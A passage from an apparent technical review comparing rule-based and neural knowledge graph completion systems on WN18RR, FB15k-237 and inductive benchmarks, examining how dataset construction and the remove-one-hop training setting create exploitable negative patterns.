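| AnyBURL, logistic regression | 0.504 | 0.532 | 0.476 | 0.129 |
| NBFNet | 0.551 | 0.561 | 0.541 | 0.274 |
| A\*Net | 0.551 | 0.559 | 0.543 | 0.280 |

NBFNet's lead over the rules is more than twice as large on head queries as on tail queries, and much of it comes from a single relation, hypernym, which accounts for 1,251 of the 3,134 test facts. On hypernym head queries, NBFNet's MRR is more than double that of the rules. When Betz and colleagues replaced only the rule system's result for these queries with NBFNet's, the overall MRR rose from 0.504 to 0.533, closing more than 60% of the gap to NBFNet.

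By contrast, the systems do equally well on head queries for the second most common relation, which links words derived from each other and has 1,074 test facts. This relation is symmetric, so a test fact is easy to predict if the training graph contains its reverse. In *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties*, Pinter and Eisenstein (2018) tested a baseline that only reversed known facts. It had an MRR of 0.353 on all of WN18RR, because four of the eleven relations are symmetric. A large part of every system's score on this benchmark therefore requires only this simple rule, and neither kind of system has an advantage there.

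Head queries for hypernym are harder. Suppose the query is hypernym(?, bird of prey) and the answer is "owl". Falcons and bald eagles are also birds of prey, so a system that looks for positive evidence may propose them. But the relation records only direct broader terms, and the graph may already list "falcon" under "hawk" and "bald eagle" under "eagle". A system that uses these links can rule out both and rank "owl" higher.

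### Adding and deleting single facts

Betz and colleagues tested whether the networks use the pattern by changing the graph one fact at a time, without retraining the networks, and measuring the effect on the scores. They ran two versions of these perturbation tests.

In the first version, they gave the right answer an extra hypernym. For the test fact hypernym(owl, bird of prey), they scored "owl", added a fact such as hypernym(owl, furniture) with a randomly chosen broader term, and scored "owl" again. They restored the graph before testing the next fact. As a control, they linked "owl" to the same random word through a different, randomly chosen relation.

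The second version removed a hypernym from a wrong answer. They picked a random word with a hypernym in the training graph, say "chair", and scored the false fact hypernym(chair, bird of prey) before and after deleting the real hypernym of "chair". As a control, they deleted some other fact about "chair" instead.

The table gives the averages over the 1,251 test facts. The scores are the network's values before it converts them to numbers between 0 and 1, so they can be negative.

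| Change to the graph | Network | Score before | Effect of the hypernym fact | Effect of the control fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fact about the right answer | NBFNet | 2.39 | −3.86 | −0.64 |
| Add a fact about the right answer | A\*Net | 3.53 | −2.89 | −0.68 |
| Delete a fact about a wrong answer | NBFNet | −3.94 | +2.70 | +0.41 |
| Delete a fact about a wrong answer | A\*Net | −2.79 | +1.54 | +0.10 |

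Adding one hypernym lowered NBFNet's average score for the right answer from 2.39 to −1.47, or from about 0.92 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its MRR on hypernym head queries fell from 0.274 to 0.088 with the added hypernym and to 0.227 with the control. The share of right answers in the top ten fell from 43% to 13%, compared with 37% for the control. A\*Net's MRR fell from 0.281 to 0.121, and to 0.242 with the control.

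Dilution by an extra message probably does not explain most of this effect, because the controls also add a message and lower NBFNet's score by only a sixth as much. Betz and colleagues suggest that the smaller falls in the controls may come from other negative patterns, but dilution could also explain them.

The broader terms were chosen at random, so the network might lower the score because the added term is a poor fit, not because "owl" already has a broader term. A link to "furniture", for example, implies that an owl is a piece of furniture, which has little in common with birds of prey. The control uses the same random word, but other relations may imply less about what kind of thing an owl is. A better test would add a closely related broader term, such as "bird". If the score fell just as far, the number of broader terms would clearly be the cause.

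The same figures also show that the networks don't rely on this pattern alone. Combining the two versions of the test gives four average scores for NBFNet:

| | No hypernym in the graph | Has a hypernym |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.39 | −1.47 |
| Randomly chosen wrong answer | −1.24 | −3.94 |

NBFNet gives a candidate a lower score if it already has a hypernym, by 3.86 for right answers and 2.70 for wrong ones. Right answers still score higher than wrong ones, by 3.63 without a hypernym and 2.47 with one, so NBFNet must also use other information, possibly including positive rules such as AnyBURL's. An existing hypernym counts strongly against a candidate but does not rule it out. The effect also varies, especially for A\*Net, where the standard deviation of the change after a deletion (1.57) is as large as the average change.

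### Giving the rules the missing information

If the rules do worse because they cannot express this pattern, then adding it should help them. Betz and colleagues added one term to the logistic regression:

score = σ(b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ + βz)

For a head query about hypernym, the existence feature z is 1 if the candidate already has a hypernym in another fact in the training graph, and 0 otherwise. The system learns the weight of z, β, together with the rule weights.

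Suppose the rules that propose "falcon" for hypernym(?, bird of prey) contribute a total of 1.5, including the constant b, and those for "owl" contribute 0.5. Without the new feature, "falcon" scores 0.82 and "owl" 0.62, so "falcon" ranks first. If β is −4, the score of "falcon" drops to 0.08 because it already has a hypernym, and "owl" ranks first.

The system did learn a large negative value for β. The MRR on hypernym head queries nearly doubled, from 0.129 to 0.238, and the overall MRR rose from 0.504 to 0.525, closing a little under half of the gap to NBFNet. On the zoo dataset, the equivalent feature raised the rule system from chance to a perfect score.

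This is better evidence than the perturbation tests that the pattern matters for the benchmark, since the feature records only whether a hypernym exists. The feature's success also depends on the rules. The training graph has about 34,800 hypernym facts and WN18RR has 40,943 entities, so ruling out every word with a hypernym still leaves at least 6,100 candidates. Ranking these at random would give an MRR below 0.002. Elimination was enough to find Bobby because he was the only student left, but on WN18RR it works only when other evidence has already narrowed the candidates to related words, such as those connected with birds of prey.

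Betz and colleagues then added every existence feature of this kind. There are four for each pair of relations, according to whether the head or tail of the proposed fact already occurs as the head or tail of another fact. The overall MRR rose to 0.534, which Betz and colleagues take as a sign that there are more negative patterns to exploit. That may be right, but the result for hypernym head queries hardly changed (0.238 to 0.245), and most of the further gain came from tail queries, which rose from 0.530 to 0.544. Existence features can also have positive weights, so some of the extra gain may come from favouring likely answers. For example, a word that is already the broader term of many others is a good candidate to be the broader term of one more.

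### An earlier system with the same idea

Pinter and Eisenstein had proposed using this constraint on WN18RR three years before NBFNet. In their example, a system mistakenly links "cat" to "boat". If "cat" already has a hypernym, a system that considers the whole graph can reject the link, since a word should not have two hypernyms.

Their system, M3GM, reorders the 100 best candidates from TransE, an embedding model that in this case used word vectors learned from text. It adds each candidate fact to the graph in turn and counts small structures, such as words with two or more hypernyms. M3GM learns a weight for each of about 3,000 such counts. The reordering raised the MRR on the test set from 0.466 to 0.498.

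One example closely resembles the zoo. For the query has_part(austria, ?), TransE ranked Vienna tenth, below Germany, Hungary, France and the European Union. All the candidates above Vienna were already parts of something in the graph, mostly of Europe, while Vienna was not yet part of anything. M3GM had learned to score facts higher when they made an entity part of something for the first time, so it moved Vienna to first place. This works on the benchmark, but it isn't a constraint of the domain, because something can be part of several larger things, as when a city belongs to both a country and a region.

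When Cho, Rodriguez and colleagues (2020) reran M3GM for *Leveraging WordNet Paths for Neural Hypernym Prediction*, it ranked the right answer first for 16.2% of head queries about hypernym on the validation set, but only 1.2% of tail queries. Tail queries should be easier, because a word may have hundreds of narrower terms but rarely has more than one direct broader term. A constraint that helps only with head queries would explain the difference, but Cho and colleagues don't give TransE's results by direction, so the difference may have existed before M3GM reordered the candidates.

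### Does WordNet allow several hypernyms?

Betz and colleagues describe hypernym as a relation in which each word has exactly one broader term, and state that this pattern holds in the training graph and carries over to the test set. This is nearly true, but some words have more than one. Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, counted 1,421 noun synsets with two or more hypernyms in WordNet 3.0, the version from which WN18RR comes. That is about 1.7% of the 82,115 noun synsets that Hristov (2026) reports. "Potato", for instance, comes under starches, solanaceous vegetables (the family that includes tomatoes) and root vegetables.

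Some of these extra hypernyms may be mistakes or may express a different relation. In an earlier project, linguists reviewed the list and kept one hypernym for each synset. Hristov had four small language models make the same choice for 1,339 synsets, and they agreed with the linguists in only 45% to 54% of cases, about as often as guessing between two options would. The models were weak, but the result gives no sign that one hypernym is usually the obvious choice, and for "altar boy" both seem reasonable.

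WN18RR also contains exceptions. Cho and colleagues note that some words have one hypernym in the training set and another in the validation or test set. For these words, the pattern counts against the right answer. They can't be very common. The training set has about 28,000 noun hypernym facts, so even if WN18RR included all 1,421 exceptional synsets, they would be only about 5% of its nouns with a hypernym.

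The label "N-to-1" can hide such exceptions. Strictly, it means that many heads share a tail but each head has only one tail. In practice, researchers often use a looser criterion. *A Pluggable Common Sense-Enhanced Framework for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024), for example, requires an average of fewer than 1.5 tails per head and more than 1.5 heads per tail. A relation can meet this criterion even if almost half of its heads have two tails, so the label alone is a poor reason to add a strict only-one-tail rule. A learned weight is safer because strong positive evidence can still outweigh it.

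### Is the pattern a shortcut?

There is a good case that elimination is more than a dataset regularity. It can rest on a real constraint, and the constraint here holds for the great majority of WordNet's words. On this view, the networks have learned something true that AnyBURL's rules cannot express.

On WN18RR, however, a missing hypernym also reveals which facts the benchmark's builders held out. Cho and colleagues describe WordNet's nouns as a single hierarchy with "entity" at the top. Every other noun should therefore have a hypernym above it, and a common noun without one in the training graph probably lacks it only because the fact is in the validation or test set. This inference is less certain for verbs, which form 599 separate trees, because the verb at the top of each tree has no hypernym. Some names, such as "Rome", also lack hypernyms because a separate relation links them to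 their broader term.

By a rough estimate, a missing hypernym in the training graph can make a word several times more likely to be a test answer, even before the query is taken into account. Of all the entities in WN18RR, about 3% are correct answers to a head query for hypernym in the test set. Among the 6,100 or more entities without a hypernym in the training graph, the share could be as high as 20%.

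According to the documentation of AmpliGraph, a link-prediction library, 209 entities in the test set and 198 in the validation set occur in no training fact. They are candidates only because they appear in held-out facts, so their presence on the candidate list leaks information about those facts. This leak can't contribute much to the MRR, though. NBFNet stores no entity vectors and receives no messages from these entities, so it cannot tell them apart. Even if a system ranked all 400 or so first, in random order, a right answer among them would have an average reciprocal rank of only about 0.02.

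Whether the larger gap in hypernym facts would exist outside the benchmark depends on how people use the predictions. Suppose an editor asks which other words in the finished WordNet should come under "bird of prey". Nearly all the nouns already have a hypernym, so any missing fact would add another, as with "potato", which has three. The pattern lowers the scores of these answers. If the editor instead wants to place a new word, the query is hypernym(new word, ?), a tail query, and the pattern can't help with it. The pattern helps with head queries only when the graph contains many words that don't yet have a place in the hierarchy, as it does after random deletion.

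The constraint is therefore real knowledge about WordNet, but much of the advantage it gives on WN18RR depends on how researchers split the data. Two experiments could measure how much. One would test the networks only on words with several hypernyms, hiding one and leaving the others in the graph. If the pattern is as strong as the perturbation tests suggest, the networks should lose much of their lead over the rules on these words. The other would hold out a larger share of the hypernym facts. More words would then lack a hypernym in the graph, so elimination would rule out fewer candidates and should contribute less to the networks' lead.

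## Why does linking two entities lower a network's score on the Freebase benchmark?

On FB15k-237, which comes from Freebase, NBFNet and A\*Net tend to give a candidate a lower score if it has a direct link to the query entity. The benchmark's builders deleted every test fact whose two entities already share a fact in the training graph, so such a candidate is never the right answer to a test query. The networks benefit from this pattern, but it exists only in the benchmark. In an ordinary graph, a link between two entities usually makes a second one more likely. The constraint that helps the networks on WN18RR, by contrast, mostly holds in WordNet itself.

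### Benchmarks that leaked their answers

The deletion was part of fixing a flaw in two older benchmarks, FB15k and WN18, in which many test facts were training facts in another form. FB15k-237 and WN18RR replaced them. Freebase stored facts in pairs, one for each direction. For example, one fact gives James Ivory as the director of *A Room with a View*, and another lists the film among those he directed. FB15k's builders split the facts at random, so one member of a pair often went into the training graph and the other into the test set.

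Toutanova and Chen (2015), in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, built a simple model that uses only direct links between two entities in the training graph and learns which relations tend to occur together. On FB15k, it had an MRR of 0.791, compared with 0.631 for the embedding model DistMult. In 80.9% of FB15k's test facts and 94.0% of WN18's, the two entities already had such a link.

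Other researchers got similar results with plain rules. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reported that a simple rule-based model matched the best published systems on both FB15k and WN18. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) tested a rule that used one relation to predict another when their facts overlapped by more than 80%. The rule ranked the right answer first for 71.6% of queries on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18, while the best embedding models in the same study scored 73.8% and 94.6%.

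Besides reversed facts, FB15k leaked answers through near-duplicate relations. Some Freebase facts have more than two participants, such as a footballer, a team and the position the footballer plays there. FB15k flattens these facts into direct links between two of the participants, and these links often repeat another relation. Most footballers play in the same position throughout their careers, so the relation for a player's position in a team nearly duplicates the one for the player's usual position. Akrami and colleagues found 84 pairs of near-duplicate relations in FB15k, and in 80 of them at least one relation came from flattening.

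The next table shows how scores fell after the repair. The first three rows come from Toutanova and Chen, and the others from Akrami and colleagues. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Toutanova and Chen ranked only candidates of a plausible type. AMIE is a rule miner, and TuckER and RotatE are embedding models.

| Model | Benchmarks | MRR before repair | MRR after repair |
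|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links only | FB15k, FB15k-237 | 0.791 | 0.063 |
| Entity frequency only | FB15k, FB15k-237 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| DistMult | FB15k, FB15k-237 | 0.631 | 0.253 |
| TuckER | FB15k, FB15k-237 | 0.79 | 0.355 |
| AMIE | FB15k, FB15k-237 | 0.797 | 0.308 |
| RotatE | WN18, WN18RR | 0.95 | 0.476 |
| AMIE | WN18, WN18RR | 0.94 | 0.357 |

AMIE's score fell about as much as those of the embedding models, so the leak had inflated the scores of both kinds of system. The one model whose score did not fall uses only how often each entity appears as the head or tail of a relation. Popularity was therefore as useful after the repair as before, and on FB15k-237 this model scored within 0.02 of DistMult.

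The leak also distorted comparisons between models. On FB15k, ComplEx had a Hits@10 of 83.2%, while the older embedding model TransE had only 62.4%. On FB15k-237, TransE was ahead, with 47.5% to ComplEx's 42.3%.

A system that answers by reversing known facts has learned a very reliable rule. Akrami and colleagues object that the rule is useless, because if a graph always stores both directions of a fact together, nobody will need to predict one from the other. They are criticizing the benchmark rather than the models, so the objection applies equally to a rule miner and a neural network.

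### How the repair created a new pattern

To build FB15k-237, Toutanova and Chen started with the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k. If at least 97% of the entity pairs in two relations matched, in the same or reversed order, they treated the relations as duplicates or inverses and kept only one. This left 237 relations.

Toutanova and Chen then removed from the validation and test sets every fact whose two entities were directly linked in the training graph, to catch easy cases that the comparison of relations had missed. They admitted that such links could legitimately occur in a realistic setting.

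Suppose the data record that Maria both lives and works in Lisbon. If the random split puts livesIn(maria, lisbon) in the training graph and worksIn(maria, lisbon) in the test set, the second step deletes the test fact. If it puts both facts in the training graph, both stay. The training graph therefore contains many pairs of entities joined by several links, but no test fact joins two entities that are already linked there.

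Betz and colleagues call the resulting pattern the only-one-link rule. It states that

p(x, y) implies not q(x, y), for any two different relations p and q.

The rule holds only when p(x, y) is in the training graph and q(x, y) is a possible test fact. It is false within the training graph, where Maria has two links to Lisbon. Unlike the hypernym pattern on WN18RR, the rule applies to every relation and to both head and tail queries. This fits Betz and colleagues' comparison of the systems on FB15k-237, where the networks' lead was spread fairly evenly over relations and directions.

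WN18RR does not have this pattern. It omits one relation from each pair of inverses but keeps symmetric relations, so the training graph often contains the reverse of a test fact. In those cases, a direct link between the two entities is the best evidence a system could have for the test fact.

On FB15k-237, the pattern puts rule miners at a disadvantage. Consider the rule

worksIn(X, Y) ← livesIn(X, Y)

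For the query worksIn(maria, ?), a rule that people work where they live proposes only places already linked to Maria. On this test set, such a rule can never propose the right answer, and every candidate it adds should rank lower. AnyBURL cannot detect this because it estimates confidence from the training graph, where many people do live and work in the same city. A logistic regression over the rules has the same problem because it learns its weights from the same graph.

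### The remove-one-hop setting

Pairs with several links are common in the training facts, but the networks learn the only-one-link pattern through an optional training setting called remove-one-hop. In the original configuration files for NBFNet and A\*Net, this setting is on for FB15k-237 and off for WN18RR.

With remove-one-hop on, the program hides the fact under prediction and every other link between the same two entities. When the network trains on worksIn(maria, lisbon), livesIn(maria, lisbon) is also hidden, so the network has to use a longer path, such as one through Maria's employer. According to a comment in the published code, immediate links are hidden so that the network learns non-trivial paths. This aim is reasonable, because training does less to make a network learn anything else when it can read most answers from a closely related relation.

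The setting also makes training resemble the FB15k-237 test, where right answers never have a direct link to the query entity. It hides these links during training, where right answers would otherwise often have them. The program hides no links at test time, so wrong candidates keep theirs.

This explains why the network would stop using direct links as evidence for an answer, but not fully why it uses them as evidence against one. The network may learn to treat a link as a sign of a false fact, because true facts in training never have another link between their entities, while corrupted facts sometimes do. But at least one published version of the code also hides the links between the query entity and the corrupted candidates in the same batch, so the network would never score a linked candidate during training, whether true or false. In that case, the low scores at test time could be a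 side effect of how it responds to an unfamiliar kind of candidate. Betz and colleagues find the behaviour difficult to describe exactly and leave the mechanism to future work.

Developers could easily choose this setting without knowing about the pattern. Toutanova and Chen filtered the validation set in the same way as the test set, so anyone who tries the setting both ways and keeps the better validation score will turn it on. Choosing settings on separate data, the usual safeguard, doesn't help because both sets have the same artificial gap.

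### An invented graph with an obvious answer

Betz and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small graph called the uni dataset, in which students ask a professor questions and the professor answers them. Anna has asked a question, but the professor's answer to her is missing from the graph and serves as the test fact. Bernd belongs to the same university, but the graph contains no question from him and no answer to him. The full dataset has three copies of this group, each with its own professor, Anna and Bernd, all at the same university.

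For the query answered(professor, ?), the filtered ranking removes the students the graph already lists as answered by the professor. Anna is the sensible choice among the rest, since everyone else who asked this professor a question received an answer. AnyBURL finds a one-condition rule that captures this.

With remove-one-hop off, NBFNet and A\*Net ranked Anna first in all ten training runs, as did AnyBURL's rules and ComplEx. With the setting on, NBFNet's average MRR over the head and tail queries fell from 1.00 to 0.28, and A\*Net's fell to 0.20. NBFNet ranked Bernd above Anna in all ten runs, and A\*Net did in nine.

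When the network trains on the fact that the professor answered a student, the program also hides that student's question. This leaves the student, like Bernd, with only a membership link to the university. Every right answer in training therefore lacks a visible link to the professor, but Anna still has one during the test.

The head query, answered(?, anna), gives a similar result. NBFNet's MRR was 0.33 with no variation between runs, so it ranked the right professor third every time. The two ranked higher were presumably the other professors, whom this Anna had never asked anything.

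NBFNet can represent the rule that professors answer the people who ask them, and it reliably learns this rule when the setting is off. When the setting is on, it hides the rule's only condition whenever the rule would apply, so the network cannot learn the rule. A network's failure to follow a simple rule may therefore come from its configuration rather than its design.

The uni dataset is too small to show which feature of Anna lowers her score. The network might give a lower score to anyone linked to the professor in the query, or to anyone who has asked any professor a question. The tests on FB15k-237 can distinguish between these possibilities.

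### Adding a link to the right answer

Betz and colleagues ran perturbation tests on FB15k-237 like those on WN18RR. For each test fact, they added another fact linking the same two entities by a randomly chosen relation, then measured the score again. As a control, they instead added two facts, each linking one of the two entities to a random third entity.

With remove-one-hop on, the extra link lowered NBFNet's average score for the right answer to a tail query from 2.91 to 1.13, and A\*Net's from 2.89 to 0.45. The controls changed these averages by less than 0.1, even though they added twice as many facts. The effect therefore depends on a link between the query entity and the candidate, not just on either of them having more links.

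Deleting links had the opposite effect. The researchers took false facts about pairs of entities that were linked in the training graph and removed the link. For tail queries, NBFNet's average score for these false facts rose by 1.49 and A\*Net's by 1.73, while deleting a different fact about the candidate made almost no difference. The results for head queries were similar.

Individual cases varied widely around these averages. For NBFNet, the standard deviation of the change after adding a link was 2.20, larger than the average fall of 1.78, and some scores did not fall. Betz and colleagues suggest that an added fact can also complete a positive pattern, which would offset the penalty. For example, if the random relation was livesIn and the query was about where someone works, the new link might count both for and against the answer.

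They then trained both networks again with the setting off and repeated the test. The table shows the MRR over all test queries.

| Network | Remove-one-hop | Original graph | Link to the right answer added | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | On | 0.416 | 0.287 | 0.410 |
| NBFNet | Off | 0.371 | 0.454 | 0.368 |
| A\*Net | On | 0.412 | 0.256 | 0.410 |
| A\*Net | Off | 0.370 | 0.406 | 0.368 |

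Adding the link gives away the answer, in a sense, because it connects the query entity directly to the correct candidate. With the setting off, both networks use the link and their MRR rises. Their MRR falls when the setting is on, even though the design and the training facts are the same.

The increase with the setting off isn't clear evidence of rule learning either. The added relation was random, so it should usually have had little logical connection to the query. A network that applied only specific rules, such as the one about living and working in the same city, should have gained from only some relations. The large average gain suggests that NBFNet also generally favors candidates close to the query entity. Separate results for each added relation would show how much of the gain comes from relations that imply the answer.

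Without the setting, NBFNet's MRR on the original graph is 0.371, only slightly better than the 0.360 of AnyBURL with logistic regression in the same comparison. Changing this one training option removes most of NBFNet's published lead on FB15k-237.

### Removing linked candidates from the ranking

If the networks do well because they rank linked candidates low, other systems should improve when someone removes those candidates for them. AnyBURL's logistic regression cannot learn to do so from an extra feature, as it did for hypernyms, because the pattern does not hold among the training facts. Betz and colleagues therefore applied a filter after scoring. For each query, it deletes every candidate that has a link to the query entity in the training graph. (One sentence in their report says that the filter checks for links to the correct answer, which is a misprint; Betz words it correctly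 in the later thesis.)

| System | MRR without filter | MRR with filter |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL, logistic regression | 0.360 | 0.385 |
| NBFNet, remove-one-hop on | 0.416 | 0.417 |
| A\*Net, remove-one-hop on | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| NBFNet, remove-one-hop off | 0.371 | 0.415 |
| A\*Net, remove-one-hop off | 0.370 | 0.411 |

The filter raised the rule system's MRR by 0.025, which closed a little under half of its gap to the default NBFNet. It hardly changed the scores of the networks trained with remove-one-hop, which suggests that they had already ranked most of the linked candidates below the right answers. The networks trained without remove-one-hop regained almost all of their lost score with the filter.

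On this benchmark, nearly all the benefit of the setting seems to come from how it ranks candidates that are never right, rather than from its stated purpose of teaching better long paths. If hiding direct links had taught NBFNet better long paths, the network trained that way should still have been clearly ahead after the filter removed the linked candidates. The difference was only 0.002, and for A\*Net it was 0.004.

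The filter explains only part of the networks' lead. With linked candidates removed for every system, NBFNet is still about 0.03 ahead of the rules, whichever way it was trained. The remaining difference must come from how the systems rank candidates without a direct link. NBFNet could be combining evidence better, using rules that AnyBURL did not find, or using other negative patterns.

It is also unclear how the rule system would score if its training had accounted for the pattern. The filter removes bad candidates after training, but by then the logistic regression has already given weight to direct-link rules that are useless on this test set. Refitting the weights with direct links hidden, as remove-one-hop does for the networks, would be a closer comparison. The regression might then put more weight on longer rules, and its MRR after filtering could rise above 0.385.

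### Direct links outside the benchmark

The only-one-link pattern would mislead a system on almost any graph not filtered this way, because a missing fact in a real graph can easily join two entities that are already linked. If the graph records that Maria lives in Lisbon but not where she works, Lisbon is a good guess, but a network trained with remove-one-hop may give it a lower score because Maria and Lisbon are already linked.

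Toutanova and Chen's paper gives evidence that direct links are normally helpful, even for the facts that remain in the FB15k-237 test set. They collected sentences from the web that mention two entities together and added these mentions to the graph as a new kind of link. A mention raised the chance that a random pair of entities has a relation in the knowledge graph from 0.1% to 4.2%. Adding these links to a simple model that uses only direct links and entity frequency raised its MRR from 0.193 to 0.396 on the 23.3% of test facts with a mention. The filter for FB15k-237 had removed pairs linked in the knowledge graph but not pairs linked in text, so the textual links were still as predictive as usual.

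The YAGO3-10 benchmark, by contrast, still has many linked test pairs. Its two most common relations, which link people to the teams they are affiliated with and the teams they play for, largely duplicate each other. Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of its 5,000 test facts have a duplicate in the training graph, and that their simple overlap rule ranked the right answer first for 51.6% of queries. Rossi and colleagues had concluded from an earlier test that YAGO3-10 probably did not leak the way FB15k did, but that test looked for inverse relations and would miss duplicates that run in the same direction.

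The only-one-link pattern therefore does not hold on YAGO3-10, which is also the benchmark where NBFNet has no substantial lead over the rules. This fits well with the missing pattern being the cause, but does not prove it. Half the answers in YAGO3-10 follow from one simple rule, which also leaves less room for any system to outperform the others.

Betz points out that it is unclear whether someone with a new dataset should turn the setting on. A sensible first step is to measure the share of validation facts that join entities already linked in the training graph. If the share is close to zero, the data probably went through a filter like the one for FB15k-237. The setting will then improve the score, but that score will be a poor guide to performance on unfiltered data. If the share is substantial, the setting is likely to hurt performance.

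Researchers could also measure the harm directly on Freebase. FB15k's original test set has 59,071 facts and FB15k-237's has 20,466. Some of the discarded facts use one of the 237 relations but join two entities that have a training link, and already trained networks could be tested on these. Results on the uni dataset suggest that NBFNet would do badly on them with remove-one-hop on and much better with it off, and that AnyBURL's direct-link rules would become useful.

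### Which other results depend on the setting?

The published MRRs on FB15k-237, 0.415 for NBFNet and 0.411 for A\*Net, match what Betz and colleagues obtained with remove-one-hop on. The setting therefore affects any comparison that copies these figures, including those in which AnyBURL was still about 0.05 behind with better ways of combining its rules.

The setting probably affects systems that extend NBFNet as well. For example, Yu and colleagues reported MRRs for PN-GNN and plain NBFNet that are both so far above 0.371 that the experiments very likely used it. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two networks, since both would have the same advantage, but it matters when comparing either one with a rule system or an embedding model.

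Developers can easily pass on the setting without noticing. In a later version of the code that other models build on, it is off unless a configuration file turns it on, so developers inherit it if they start from NBFNet's configuration for FB15k-237 but not if they start from the one for WN18RR. If a network of this family has an MRR above 0.4 on FB15k-237, the setting may be the reason, and the configuration is worth checking before crediting the architecture.

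Anil and colleagues, by contrast, turned remove-one-hop off for the small inductive datasets taken from FB15k-237 because this gave the best results. They otherwise used NBFNet's published settings. They used the same settings for the datasets from NELL-995, and the published settings for WN18RR already had remove-one-hop off. They don't explain the choice further or report scores with the setting on.

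The way these datasets were made suggests a reason. For each one, the builders sampled entities and the facts around them, then held out 10% of the facts for validation and another 10% for testing. Anil and colleagues mention no step that removes linked pairs. If there was none, a held-out fact could join two entities that still have another link in the target graph, as with Maria and Lisbon. Direct links would then be useful evidence, and a setting that trains the network to penalise them would lower its score. Counting the linked pairs in these test sets would test this explanation.

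Even with remove-one-hop turned off, NBFNet had a higher MRR than AnyBURL on all four Freebase datasets, by between 0.063 and 0.137, so the setting cannot be responsible for that lead.

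## Does success on graphs with new entities show that relational knowledge transfers?

A network that does well on a graph of new entities must be using something general, but not necessarily logical rules. On the usual inductive benchmarks, a system can often rank candidates well by how close they are to the query entity, or by how often they already answer queries of the same kind. Meilicke and colleagues built a baseline that learns nothing from any other graph, and it almost matched ULTRA, a network designed to answer queries on any knowledge graph. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that rules transfer from one graph to another, although some transfer may still take place.

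### The case for testing on new entities

The argument for inductive tests comes from Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2019), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*. Suppose a graph contains many people connected with the Lakers, a basketball team in Los Angeles. An embedding model can store this connection in each person's vector and learn that such people usually live in Los Angeles. That is no help in a graph about other people in another city. By contrast, the rule

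livesIn(X, Z) ← spouseOf(X, Y), livesIn(Y, Z)

applies to couples anywhere, including those in a graph of entirely new entities.

Teru and colleagues designed a network called GraIL for this setting. To score a possible fact, GraIL extracts the entities on short paths between the fact's two ends, labels each with its distances from both ends, and passes messages among them. They proved that GraIL can represent any rule whose conditions form a path. It also beat the strongest rule learner in their inductive tests by an average of 6.75% in Hits@10. They argued that GraIL can succeed only by learning the "structural semantics" of the graph, since it receives only structural information.

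This argument is flawed because a graph's structure includes more than rules. A preference for well-connected or nearby candidates also carries over to new entities. GraIL could learn to prefer nearby candidates because it receives distances as input.

### How researchers cut the benchmarks from larger graphs

Existing benchmarks used the same entities for training and testing, so Teru and colleagues made new ones from FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995. Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, and Anil and colleagues describe the procedure:

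1. Choose some entities at random as seeds.
2. Collect the entities within two steps of each seed, adding at most 50 per seed at each step.
3. Make the training graph from the collected entities and the facts among them, then remove it from the original graph.
4. Repeat the process on what remains to get the target graph.
5. Hold out 10% of each graph's facts for validation and another 10% for testing.

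Some of the resulting datasets (v1 to v4 for each original graph) are tiny. The target graph of FB15k-237 v1 has 1,093 entities and 205 test facts, and WN18RR v1 has 188 test facts. A difference of one or two percentage points on these datasets therefore means little.

Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt (2022), in *An Open Challenge for Inductive Link Prediction on Knowledge Graphs*, made two larger datasets, called ILPC. They started from CoDEx, a collection of facts from Wikidata, and randomly split its entities into two groups, one for the training graph and one for the target graph. They kept only facts whose two entities were in the same group, then dropped disconnected pieces and any target-graph facts whose relation did not occur in the training graph. In the larger dataset, the training graph has 46,626 entities and the target graph has 29,246. Systems must rank the right answer against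 every entity in the target graph.

Both procedures discard every fact that links an entity in one graph to an entity in the other. Removing these facts contributes to both shortcuts that critics later found.

### How ULTRA handles new relations

In the datasets described so far, the target graph has new entities but no new relations, so a network like NBFNet can learn a vector for bornIn on the training graph and reuse it. In harder tests, some or all of the relations are also new, and NBFNet has no vectors for those. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ULTRA, which is designed to compute a vector for each relation from how it connects to other relations.

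ULTRA first builds a second graph, in which the nodes are relations. It links two relations if some entity occurs in facts of both. There are four types of link, according to whether the shared entity is the head or the tail in each fact. Take these three facts:

- bornIn(ana, porto)
- cityOf(porto, portugal)
- citizenOf(ana, portugal)

Porto is the tail of bornIn and the head of cityOf, so ULTRA adds a tail-to-head link between those relations. Ana is the head of both bornIn and citizenOf, which gives a head-to-head link, and Portugal gives a tail-to-tail link between cityOf and citizenOf. Now take a graph about research:

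- worksIn(kim, lab7)
- partOf(lab7, institute)
- memberOf(kim, institute)

The two graphs share no entities or relations, but their graphs of relations have the same structure. If ULTRA has learned to predict citizenOf in the first graph, it can use the same weights to predict memberOf in the second.

To answer a query, ULTRA runs two networks that closely resemble NBFNet. The first passes messages over the graph of relations. It starts with a vector of ones for the query relation and vectors of zeros for all the others. It produces a vector for each relation that reflects its position relative to the query relation. The second network passes messages over the original graph, using these vectors where NBFNet would use stored ones. ULTRA can use all of its learned weights, including one vector for each of the four link types, on any graph.

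Galkin, Yuan and colleagues trained ULTRA on FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-Medium, then tested it zero-shot (without further training) on more than 50 other graphs. ULTRA had an average MRR of 0.395, compared with 0.344 for the best published models, each trained specifically for its dataset. According to *Learning Representations for Reasoning*, 23 of the test datasets have new relations as well as new entities. This appears to be strong evidence of transfer.

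Several of the test datasets came from graphs that ULTRA had trained on, so its training data may have included some of the test facts. Shomer and colleagues checked for this problem on their own inductive datasets by retraining ULTRA without the graph each dataset came from. Hits@10 changed by less than one percentage point in four of seven cases and fell by at most 4.7 points, so the overlap probably explains little of ULTRA's success.

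### Do more detailed graphs of relations help?

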